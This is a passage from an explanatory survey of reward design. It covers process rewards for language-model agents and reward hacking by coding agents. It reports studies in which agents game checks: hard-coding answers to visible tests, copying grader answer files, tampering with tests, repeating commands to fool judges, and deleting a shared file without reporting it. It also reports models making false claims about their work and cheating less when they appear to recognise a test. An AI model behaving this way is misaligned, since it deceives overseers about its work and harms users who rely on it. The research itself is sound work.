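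Designers can often solve this by adding memory to the state. If the state includes the robot's last move, a penalty for changing direction is enough. For a similar reason, the flag-collecting agent needed a record of its flags, and the racing boat needed a record of the farthest point it had reached. As with the boat, the extra memory can make the task harder to learn. The impossibility result therefore matters most when the designer doesn't notice that the reward depends on something missing from the state.

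For small, fully known environments, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on Russell and Norvig's grid with a higher chance of slipping, and asked for two very cautious policies. An agent trained on the resulting reward quickly learned one of them. An agent trained on the usual rewards of +1 and −1 at the exits learned a policy that was close to the cautious ones but matched neither.

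The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments. Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them. A designer who tests a household robot's reward in one apartment may therefore have to change it for the next, even if the task is the same.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for three further kinds of task: those with several objectives, those in which the agent should avoid risk, and those that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a task of the last kind might require a robot to always be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it ever goes there.

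## Language-model agents paid for intermediate steps

The lamp robot had no suitable reward because its state recorded only its current room. A language model's state leaves out much less. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends when the model finishes its response or reaches a length limit. The reward is usually zero until then, and the discount factor is commonly 1.

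For longer tasks, trainers often treat a larger piece of text as one action. In a mathematics problem, this may be one reasoning step. For an agent, it is usually a tool call, such as a web search or a shell command, and the tool's output becomes part of the next state. An agent may make hundreds of calls in one task.

A single reward at the end of an attempt gives little information about which tool calls helped. GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, normally gives every step of an attempt the same credit. When an attempt fails, training therefore makes a good search in it less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

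Trainers therefore add process rewards, which are given for individual steps. People can mark each step as right or wrong, but this is expensive. A program can instead have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer, though this often gives worse labels. Either kind of label can train a process reward model, a neural network that scores new steps. For tool calls, trainers also use fixed rules or another language model as a judge.

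### Why long chains of easy steps pay

Because the return is a sum, the number of steps matters as well as their quality. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.8 to each step of a correct solution, and 0.9 to a sentence that merely restates the problem, since there is nothing wrong with it:

| Response | Sum of scores | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution in 5 steps | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| The same solution plus 20 restatements | 22.0 | 0.8 |
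| 25 restatements and no solution | 22.5 | 0.9 |

When step scores are summed, the model maximizes its reward by restating the problem for as long as it can. This is the same problem as the cup robot's repeated pickup. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, extra easy steps add nothing to it.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed this second rule for training. In their version, every step up to and including the weakest one gets the weakest step's score as its return, and every later step gets zero. They illustrate it with a response from training, in which the model had to rotate a complex number around a point. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes:

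| Step | Score | Return when scores are summed | Return from the weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With summed scores, training makes the planning steps more likely and everything after them less likely. Stopping after step 3 would have given the model a higher total, 2.71 instead of 2.54. With the weakest-step rule, training makes all the steps that led to the worst mistake less likely.

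In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the rule. They multiply each score rᵢ by the weight

e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

and then add up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value they used for training, step 7 in the example gets 82 percent of the weight.

### How well the weakest-step rule worked

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They compared step scores alone, a reward for the correct final answer alone, and a combination in which the program knew the correct answer to only a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks, using the weakest-step rule wherever step scores were involved:

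| Model | Before training | Final answer only | Step scores only | Step scores and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When the scores were summed instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average had fallen to around 30, well below the untrained model, and adding the known answers did not prevent this.

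Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers alone, and combining the two worked best for all three models. The combination's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a small competition test. The gain in speed is clearer, since with step scores the models needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

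But the weakest-step rule only delayed reward hacking when the model learned from step scores alone. At training step 270, the score from the process reward model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows.

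The rule probably contributes to this. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model has no reason to add easy steps, but it can still gain by leaving out hard ones. In the first table above, the 25 restatements without a solution score 0.9 under the weakest-step rule, while the correct solution scores 0.8. A reward for the correct answer counteracts this, and in these experiments it helped even when only one problem in ten had such a reward.

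*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a different process reward model that also scores a response by its weakest step. This model strongly resisted a search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string lowered its average score from 0.66 to 0.44, while the average for a small competing model that uses the last step's score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. But a language model trained on the weakest-step scores learned to avoid errors by writing very little instead of working on the problem.

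Across the training experiments, the scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems came from a difficult competition, so it might not have solved many under any reward. The high scores are still a serious fault, because a trainer relying on them would have thought the model was solving nearly everything.

The way the algorithm compares responses can create another loophole. Cheng and colleagues at first subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step, which penalised responses with many steps. The model learned to put its whole answer into a single step, so the process reward model had no intermediate steps to score. They fixed this by calculating the average over tokens.

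A scorer can also miss repetition. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned a process reward when its critiques of an answer resembled human critiques. After long training, it repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for the final verdict fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

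### Paying for searches only when the verdict is right

A trainer can also make the intermediate reward depend on the final result. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to decide which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical papers before it decides. It gets 1 point for the right verdict and, only if the verdict is right, another 0.5 for choosing the right tools.

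This is a gate like the one on the care robot's transport reward, except that it depends on the final result rather than on the robot's position at each step. By the formula, the possible rewards are:

| Outcome | With the gate | Without the gate | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, right tools | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right verdict, no tools | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, right tools | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
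| Wrong verdict, no tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the gate, a model that calls the right tools and then guesses between the two answers earns 1 point on average, as much as a model that always gives the right verdict without searching. With the gate, the guessing model earns 0.75.

Hu and colleagues trained the model under all three rewards. Without the gate, it searched far too often in training and in later tests. When they rewarded only the verdict, it stopped using the tools, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. They give no accuracy figures for either variant, so readers can't tell how much the gate improved the verdicts. Doubling the tool reward to 1 point made no statistically significant difference.

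The gate suits this task because a model that guesses is right half the time, so it is often eligible for the tool reward. With the same gate on a task that an untrained agent almost never completes, the agent would almost never be rewarded for a good search. It would then be back to the sparse reward that the process reward was supposed to improve.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gives an agent that operates a computer a bonus that does not depend on whether it completes the task. The agent earns the bonus for each successful tool call that does more than read information, but only the first time it makes that call with those arguments. It therefore can't earn more by repeating the same call, although it could still do so by making many calls with slightly different arguments.

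In that study, the bonus is a stronger signal than the final result wherever the agent earns it, even though the bonus has a weight of only 0.1 and the final result is worth plus or minus 1. This is because the final result contributes only about 0.07 at each step after the algorithm rescales the rewards.

### Penalties for pretending to work

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) reward whole stages of a task as well as single commands. Their agents fix software and work in a Linux terminal. Each agent first writes a plan with stages such as reproducing a fault, repairing it and testing the repair. Where possible, code checks whether each stage has met its goal, and a language model judges the rest.

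The judge can be fooled. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest something, an agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may count these as real attempts. The researchers therefore added a reward for single steps that is always either −1 or 0. It penalises an agent for:

- running the same command three times in a row
- running commands that do nothing, such as a timed pause
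- printing fixed text with a shell command
- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking a step without any action before the end
- repeating a command in the same stage when nothing has changed in between

An agent can't collect points from these rules, however often it triggers or avoids them. The best it can do is avoid losing any. The three kinds of reward combine as follows for each step:

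| Final result | Stage goal met | Stage goal missed | Penalised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Apart from penalised steps, every step in a successful attempt earns a higher reward than any step in a failed one. The stage rewards apply only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75 percent succeed. When some attempts succeed but fewer than 75 percent do, the final result alone gives the agent enough to learn from.

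The stage reward in failed attempts is small but still has a large effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every attempt fails and half of the steps belong to stages that met their goals, the rewards of −0.8 and −1.2 become +1 and −1. The gap is the same as between success and failure in a group where half of the attempts succeed. So on the hardest tasks, the judge's verdict has as much weight as success or failure would, which helps explain why agents learned to fool it.

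To test the penalties, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps, with and without them. The model solved 44.0 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, before training, 49.4 percent after training without the penalties, and 56.0 percent after training with them. After training without the penalties, it repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than before, but it hardly did so after training with them.

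The penalties clearly stopped the behaviour they target. The gain of 6.6 points is less certain, since it seems to come from one training run of each kind. Like Osei's penalty for covering dirt, they work only against tricks that someone has thought of. An agent could, for example, make a pointless change to a file between two test runs.

The researchers had a stronger language model check 5,912 stage verdicts, and it disagreed with 4.8 percent of them. This is a low error rate for ordinary behaviour, but training an agent on the verdicts will push it towards cases where they are wrong.

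### An agent paid once, at the end

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a terminal agent with no reward for single steps. T1 has 122 billion parameters and may make more than 300 tool calls in a task. When it finishes, a verifier, which is the program that decides whether the task counts as solved, runs a list of checks. The reward is

r = P / 20,

where P is the number of checks the agent's work passes. The paper calls this a "dense process reward", but the agent receives it as a single payment at the end. It is dense only in the sense that partly finished work earns something.

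The researchers base the reward on the number of checks passed, not the share, because harder tasks have more checks. Each check passed earns 0.05 points, so passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5 points, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. A task with 35 checks can be worth 1.75 points, but a task with 4, the median number, is worth at most 0.2.

T1 handles the credit problem with a critic, a second network that predicts the final score from the text so far. The algorithm credits each step with the final score minus the critic's prediction just before that step. If the critic predicted 0.3 and the final score is 0.5, the step gets a credit of 0.2. The critic can be wrong, which makes learning noisier. But its prediction doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so in principle the agent can't increase its credit by exploiting the critic's mistakes, as it could exploit those of a process reward model.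 The drawback is that the critic is as large as the agent.

To prevent gaming, Yang and colleagues filter the tasks. A language model rejects those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, easy shortcuts or checks too weak to show that the work is done. In one pass over 15,000 tasks, it accepted 5,902, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. The team then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks and had them checked again. The filter doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the tests during a run, which the next section covers.

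Even this simple reward had a side effect. In trials with a smaller model, agents worked longer and longer to pass more checks. A length penalty did not stop this, and runs grew without limit to more than 50 turns. The final version has no such penalty, and its runs levelled off at about 21 turns during training.

T1 solved 64.0 percent of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of terminal work, up from 49.4 percent before reinforcement learning. The filter's share of this gain is hard to determine. After 70 training steps, the model trained on the filtered tasks scored 61.8 percent and the one trained on a larger unfiltered set scored 59.9 percent, a difference of fewer than two tasks. The filter might still reduce cheating without changing ability, which is what the benchmark measures.

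### The dispute over intermediate rewards

Supporters of process rewards argue that a final result can't show progress on tasks the agent doesn't yet finish. Wang and colleagues followed one difficult programming task through training. The final reward was −1 at the first three checkpoints, while the share of stages that met their goals rose from 2 of 8 to 5 of 6. The agent solved the task at the fourth.

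The advantage should grow with the number of steps, and one study supports this. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained a team of agents to answer questions by searching. Removing the reward for each turn lowered performance by about 4 percent on questions that need one search step and by about 15 percent on those that need several. Each turn's reward was the change in answer quality, so the agents would gain nothing by spoiling an answer and then restoring it, as with the care robot's repaired placement reward.

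The case against process rewards is that each one gives the agent something else to exploit, as the empty replies and repeated test commands show. A poorly chosen process reward can also do harm even when the agent doesn't exploit it. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to handle customer service for an airline. They first gave 0.3 points for looking something up and 1 point for an action that matched the correct solution.

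Looking things up turned out to be equally common in successful and failed conversations, so paying for it taught the agent nothing useful. They then set each reward according to how strongly that kind of step was linked to success. Lookups earned nothing, and changes to the database that were not part of the correct solution cost 0.1 points. For the larger of their two models, the results were:

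| Training | Conversations handled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Final result only | 68.0% |
| First set of step rewards | 54.0% |
| Adjusted step rewards | 69.5% |

Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70 percent of the 14-point gap between the initial step rewards and rewarding only the final result to a lower learning rate. That leaves only about 4 points for everything else, so the gap is weaker evidence against careless process rewards than it looks. The adjusted step rewards beat rewarding only the final result by 1.5 points, or 3 of 200 test conversations, which could easily be chance.

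The evidence is strongest against summing raw step scores, which ruined training in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and against relying on a process reward model without checking the final answer. The evidence also suggests that well-designed process rewards speed up learning. Wang and colleagues' agent took no more than 10 training steps on software faults and 30 on terminal tasks to beat the best result from rewarding final outcomes alone. However, their method also changed how the algorithm groups steps for comparison, which may explain part of the speedup.

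It is still unclear whether long tasks need process rewards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of their reward. Their run with a plain pass-or-fail reward reached only 47.2 percent, but it also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic. They also did not try rewards for single steps.

Both teams report gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Wang and colleagues' larger agent improved from 69.6 to 77.3 percent, and T1 improved from 43.8 to 64.0 percent. Because the two agents started from different models, neither the final scores nor the gains show which reward is better. A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same tasks with each reward.

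## Coding agents paid for passing the final tests

T1 received a single reward after a verifier had checked its finished work. Such a reward looks safe in a long task. The agent can't collect it twice, as the cup robot could with its pickup bonus. Because no intermediate step earns points, the agent also gains nothing by circling or by taking steps that lead nowhere, which process rewards can credit.

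The user wants a working program, but the verifier can run only a limited number of tests. An agent earns the same reward for passing them whether it writes a program that works, writes one that works only on those tests, or tampers with the tests.

Training favours cheating when cheating passes the verifier more often than honest work does. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts at a hard task and works honestly in the other 900. Honest work succeeds 5 percent of the time, and cheating passes the verifier 80 percent of the time. Training then reinforces 45 honest attempts and 80 dishonest ones. Cheating makes up 10 percent of all attempts but 64 percent of the rewarded ones.

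On an easy task, where honest work succeeds 90 percent of the time, training reinforces 810 honest attempts and 80 dishonest ones. Cheating makes up 9 percent of the rewarded attempts, slightly less than its original share. So if only the reward matters, cheating spreads when it is more likely to succeed than honest work, which makes hard tasks with weak verifiers the riskiest to train on.

Verifiers that agents can game are fairly common. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found them in more than 15 percent of the tasks in five benchmarks for terminal agents.

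### Programs that pass only the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a coding agent's test results can overstate the quality of its program. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small parser for a common data format to a complete operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that it can run without limit. The researchers keep other tests hidden and use them only for scoring.

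The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select rows, join two tables and group the results. A held-out test might use a query that does all three. The specification already requires these combinations, and for every task the researchers have a reference program that passes both sets. They define the reward hacking gap as

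gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The study ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that can use many models. In each experiment, a search program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code. Two of the three search methods used the visible scores to decide which version to keep or build on. The models did not learn from these runs, so the tests affected only the search.

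Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

The most extreme exploit came from a task to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a computer. During one search, Codex produced two very different solutions:

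| Solution | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
| A table of stored answers | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

The second solution recognised the visible test programs and returned answers that the agent had worked out in advance with an existing compiler. It could not compile any other program. The search program compared only the visible test scores, so it chose this solution over the real compiler.

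Adding the held-out tests to the comparison would not necessarily have helped. If the two scores were averaged, the stored answers would still have beaten the real compiler, by 48.5 to 48. If the lower of the two scores were used, the real compiler would have won by 43 to 0. But once a search program uses the held-out tests to choose a solution, they no longer independently measure its quality.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately, guided by feedback on single features, and the features did not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped results could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though they don't think the agent meant to cheat.

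### Larger programs and weaker models

The gap grew with the size of the program. *SpecBench*'s abstract gives an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The main text gives about 27, as the increase in the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks with a reference program of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so it predicts the gap in any single task poorly.

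Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, but 40 features form 780, and each pair could fail in a way that no single-feature test would catch.

The figures for the tasks suggest a further reason. The programs get much larger from one group to the next, but the number of visible tests hardly changes:

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
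|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

In the largest tasks, each visible test has to cover almost nine times as much code as in the smallest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a long task from the effect of having fewer tests per line of code. A company that gives an agent a large project may well face both conditions.

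Weaker models had larger gaps because they did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. By contrast, larger networks did more harm in Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, but the exploit there was stopping a car on the ramp, which small networks failed to find. All of these coding models could satisfy the single-feature tests. Making the features work together took more skill, so part of a weak model's gap reflects what it couldn't do. Even the strongest models had some gap, and the stored-answer compiler came from a capable agent.

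Improving the visible tests helped only on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Extra tests help more when an agent can do the work but lacks feedback than when the work is too hard for it. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse.

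### Shortcuts in long chains of work

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, recorded what agents did as they worked, which a gap between two test scores doesn't show. The benchmark has four kinds of task: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing damaged records. Each has six steps. Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which every task needs the output of earlier ones.

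A grader outside the agent's reach recalculates the correct result. Separately, a set of rules is used to search the agent's log for exploits, such as reading answers meant for the grader, changing the code that measures performance or making up the output of a skipped step. A run can therefore produce the correct result and still count as an exploit. In one case, an agent copied the answers from a file that the grader used, which took two tool calls, compared with about eight for the honest solution.

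Thaman tested 13 models from four companies. All of them could solve most of the tasks honestly. The table gives the share of runs with an exploit for six of them:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

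The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero used exploits more than 20 times as often as V3. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to take shortcuts, but Thaman warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since all of the later training differed between the two models.

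The exact figures for V3 are also uncertain. According to the description of the experiment, each model had about 60 scored steps for each kind of task, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7 percent, but the paper reports rates between 0.4 and 0.8 percent for V3 on each kind. An error of this size would be too small to explain the difference between the two models.

Reinforcement learning also does not always lead to cheating. Thaman says the Claude 4.5 models' training included it, yet these models used no exploits on the standard tasks.

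In the harder versions, the agents had the same shortcuts available, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, as one would expect if agents turn to shortcuts when honest work becomes less likely to succeed. The increase for the two Claude models is too small to be convincing on its own, and the evidence is the consistent rise across all the models.

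Longer chains also led to more exploits. The rate stayed low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, then jumped at five and levelled off. Thaman traces the jump to the fifth step, which in all four kinds of task is the first one the agent can't check for itself. Before that, it can confirm that its files have the right format or its counts agree. The fifth step depends on hidden data or on a limit that only the grader measures. So the agents may have been responding to the lack of feedback more than to the length of the chain.

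Thaman made the tests harder to exploit by restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the grading code, varying intermediate results at random and checking each step. Across all models and tasks, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so the agents could complete nearly as many tasks without the shortcuts.

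### Attempts that never earned a reward

Desai and colleagues designed *SWE-Marathon* from the start to resist cheating. Its 20 tasks include writing a compiler, copying a chat service and rebuilding a large system in another programming language. The team estimates that each task would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, while agents get between two and ten. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination solved more than 30 percent.

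A language model then helped the team to review each run for signs of cheating:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried some kind of exploit | 179 | 13.8% |
| It submitted work that contained one | 132 | 10.2% |
| The exploit earned a reward | 0 | 0% |

The exploits used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so an agent could make between two and twenty dishonest attempts with the tokens needed for one honest attempt. This difference would matter to any agent with a limited token budget, even if its reward did not penalize token use.

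Exploit rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 percent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7. The software around the model also mattered, so a single cheating rate for a model can be misleading. In a sample of failed runs, exploits accounted for 24 percent of GPT-5.5's failures in Codex and 57 percent in Terminus, a simpler program.

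Before releasing the benchmark, the team had agents search each task for ways to pass without doing the work. The project's records list 12 exploits that the team found and closed this way. The agent cannot access the final tests during a run. Before scoring, the verifier checks for signs of tampering, such as altered tests or tools, and gives no reward if it finds any. For some tasks, another agent tries out the finished product in a browser.

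The zero in the table covers only exploits that the reviewers recognised. If an agent fooled both the verifier and the reviewers, its run would count as an honest success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower limits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on reviewers' judgement by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted exploits.

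If Desai and colleagues used their verifier to train a model, cheating would earn no reward and should become rarer. But they tested finished models, which already tended to cheat because of their earlier training. The strict verifier made the scores trustworthy but did not reduce the agents' attempts to cheat.

### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

All these results come from models that companies have since replaced. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers newer models. Its reward hacking test puts agents through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which they cheat. The scenarios use 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

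The tracker has results for 20 models. The following eight include the lowest and the highest:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
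| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the seven models with the lowest rates. But Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a model's developer is not a reliable guide to its behavior.

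Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary on the way. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It met this goal by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Because the definition is broader, Gray Swan's rates are not comparable with Thaman's or with those from *SWE-Marathon*.

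The choice of scenarios also affects measured cheating rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported early results from another benchmark for cheating, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. The two models have equal rates on Gray Swan's test.

### What changes when an agent knows it is being measured

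Peralice looked more closely at Fable 5.2 because its rate was low. In one test environment that offers an obvious way to cheat, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line gave no instruction and did not mention cheating.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
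| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model's behavior hardly changed, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison uses a single environment.

For comparison, peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose grader had unintended weaknesses, and the model exploited them. It also made false statements about some of its solutions, which at first led peralice to think the graders had flagged honest work by mistake. A model may thus avoid the obvious traps in a test and still exploit unintended flaws.

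This means that a low cheating rate has two possible readings. The model may be honest, or it may recognise most tests and behave better in them. Suppose one agent cheats in 10 percent of all runs, whatever it believes. Another cheats in 7 percent of runs when it thinks someone is testing it and in 34 percent when it doesn't. If the second agent recognises 89 percent of tests, its measured rate is

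0.89 × 7% + 0.11 × 34% ≈ 10%.

The two agents get the same score, but in real work that neither mistakes for a test, the first cheats 10 percent of the time and the second 34 percent. A newer model's better score could therefore come from more honesty, better recognition of tests, or both.

Other evidence suggests that models of this generation commonly recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this inside Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released together with Fable 5.2. In 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the change, a reader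 can't correct the measured rates for it.

The effect of the added line could also have a more innocent explanation. A model may be unsure whether a shortcut is allowed, and a mention of measurement may suggest that the user wants careful, honest work. Explicit rules can have an effect of similar size. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that, in tests of 22 models on computer security problems, the strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some problems by cheating, and for four the instructions increased cheating. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test system. So even if Fable 5.2 took the line as a hint about what the user wanted, a tester couldn't rely on such hints to stop other models.

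### Habit or reasoning about the grader

One of two competing explanations for cheating in this research is that it is a habit. On this account, training rewarded shortcuts often enough that the model now uses them widely, even where they earn no reward. The contrast between the two DeepSeek models fits this explanation, as do the 132 exploits in *SWE-Marathon* that earned nothing. InternetUA reports that in an Anthropic study from August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour, so the habit may spread beyond the tasks where they learned it.

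The alternative is that the model reasons about what the grader will reward and then does that. Many agents write down such reasoning. Among the models in Thaman's study that show their reasoning, 72 percent of runs with an exploit included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was more efficient. An agent in *SWE-Marathon* described its plan as "a bit of a loophole" and was glad that the grading was automated. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) gives an example from training, in which Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and the evaluation group METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

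A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it used an exploit. Thaman notes that the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and 28 percent of the runs with exploits contained no justification.

Training may also have taught a model to consider how its actions will affect its later training. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes does this without prompting. Their best guess is that this grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, a pattern that OpenAI and Apollo Research also studied in July 2026. In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model tried to protect goals that it took to be its developer's. But a model with worse goals could protect them in the same way, by behaving well until training ends.

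A model that cheats out of habit should keep cheating when it learns that someone is measuring its behaviour, while cheating that depends on reasoning about the grader should change. By this standard, Fable 5.1's cheating looks more like habit and Fable 5.2's more like reasoning, although a single test environment isn't enough to be sure.

How much a strict verifier can achieve depends on why the model cheats. If cheating is mainly a habit, training against a verifier that never rewards it should make it rarer everywhere, including in work nobody checks. If cheating comes from reasoning about the grader, the same training might teach the model to tell strict verifiers from lax ones, and the model could go back to cheating wherever the tests are weak.

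## What the cases share, and the design rules they support

The circling bicycle and the coding agent that stored its answers are nearly thirty years apart, but in both cases the designer rewarded something the intended behaviour would produce, and the agent found another way to get the reward. The table compares twelve cases.

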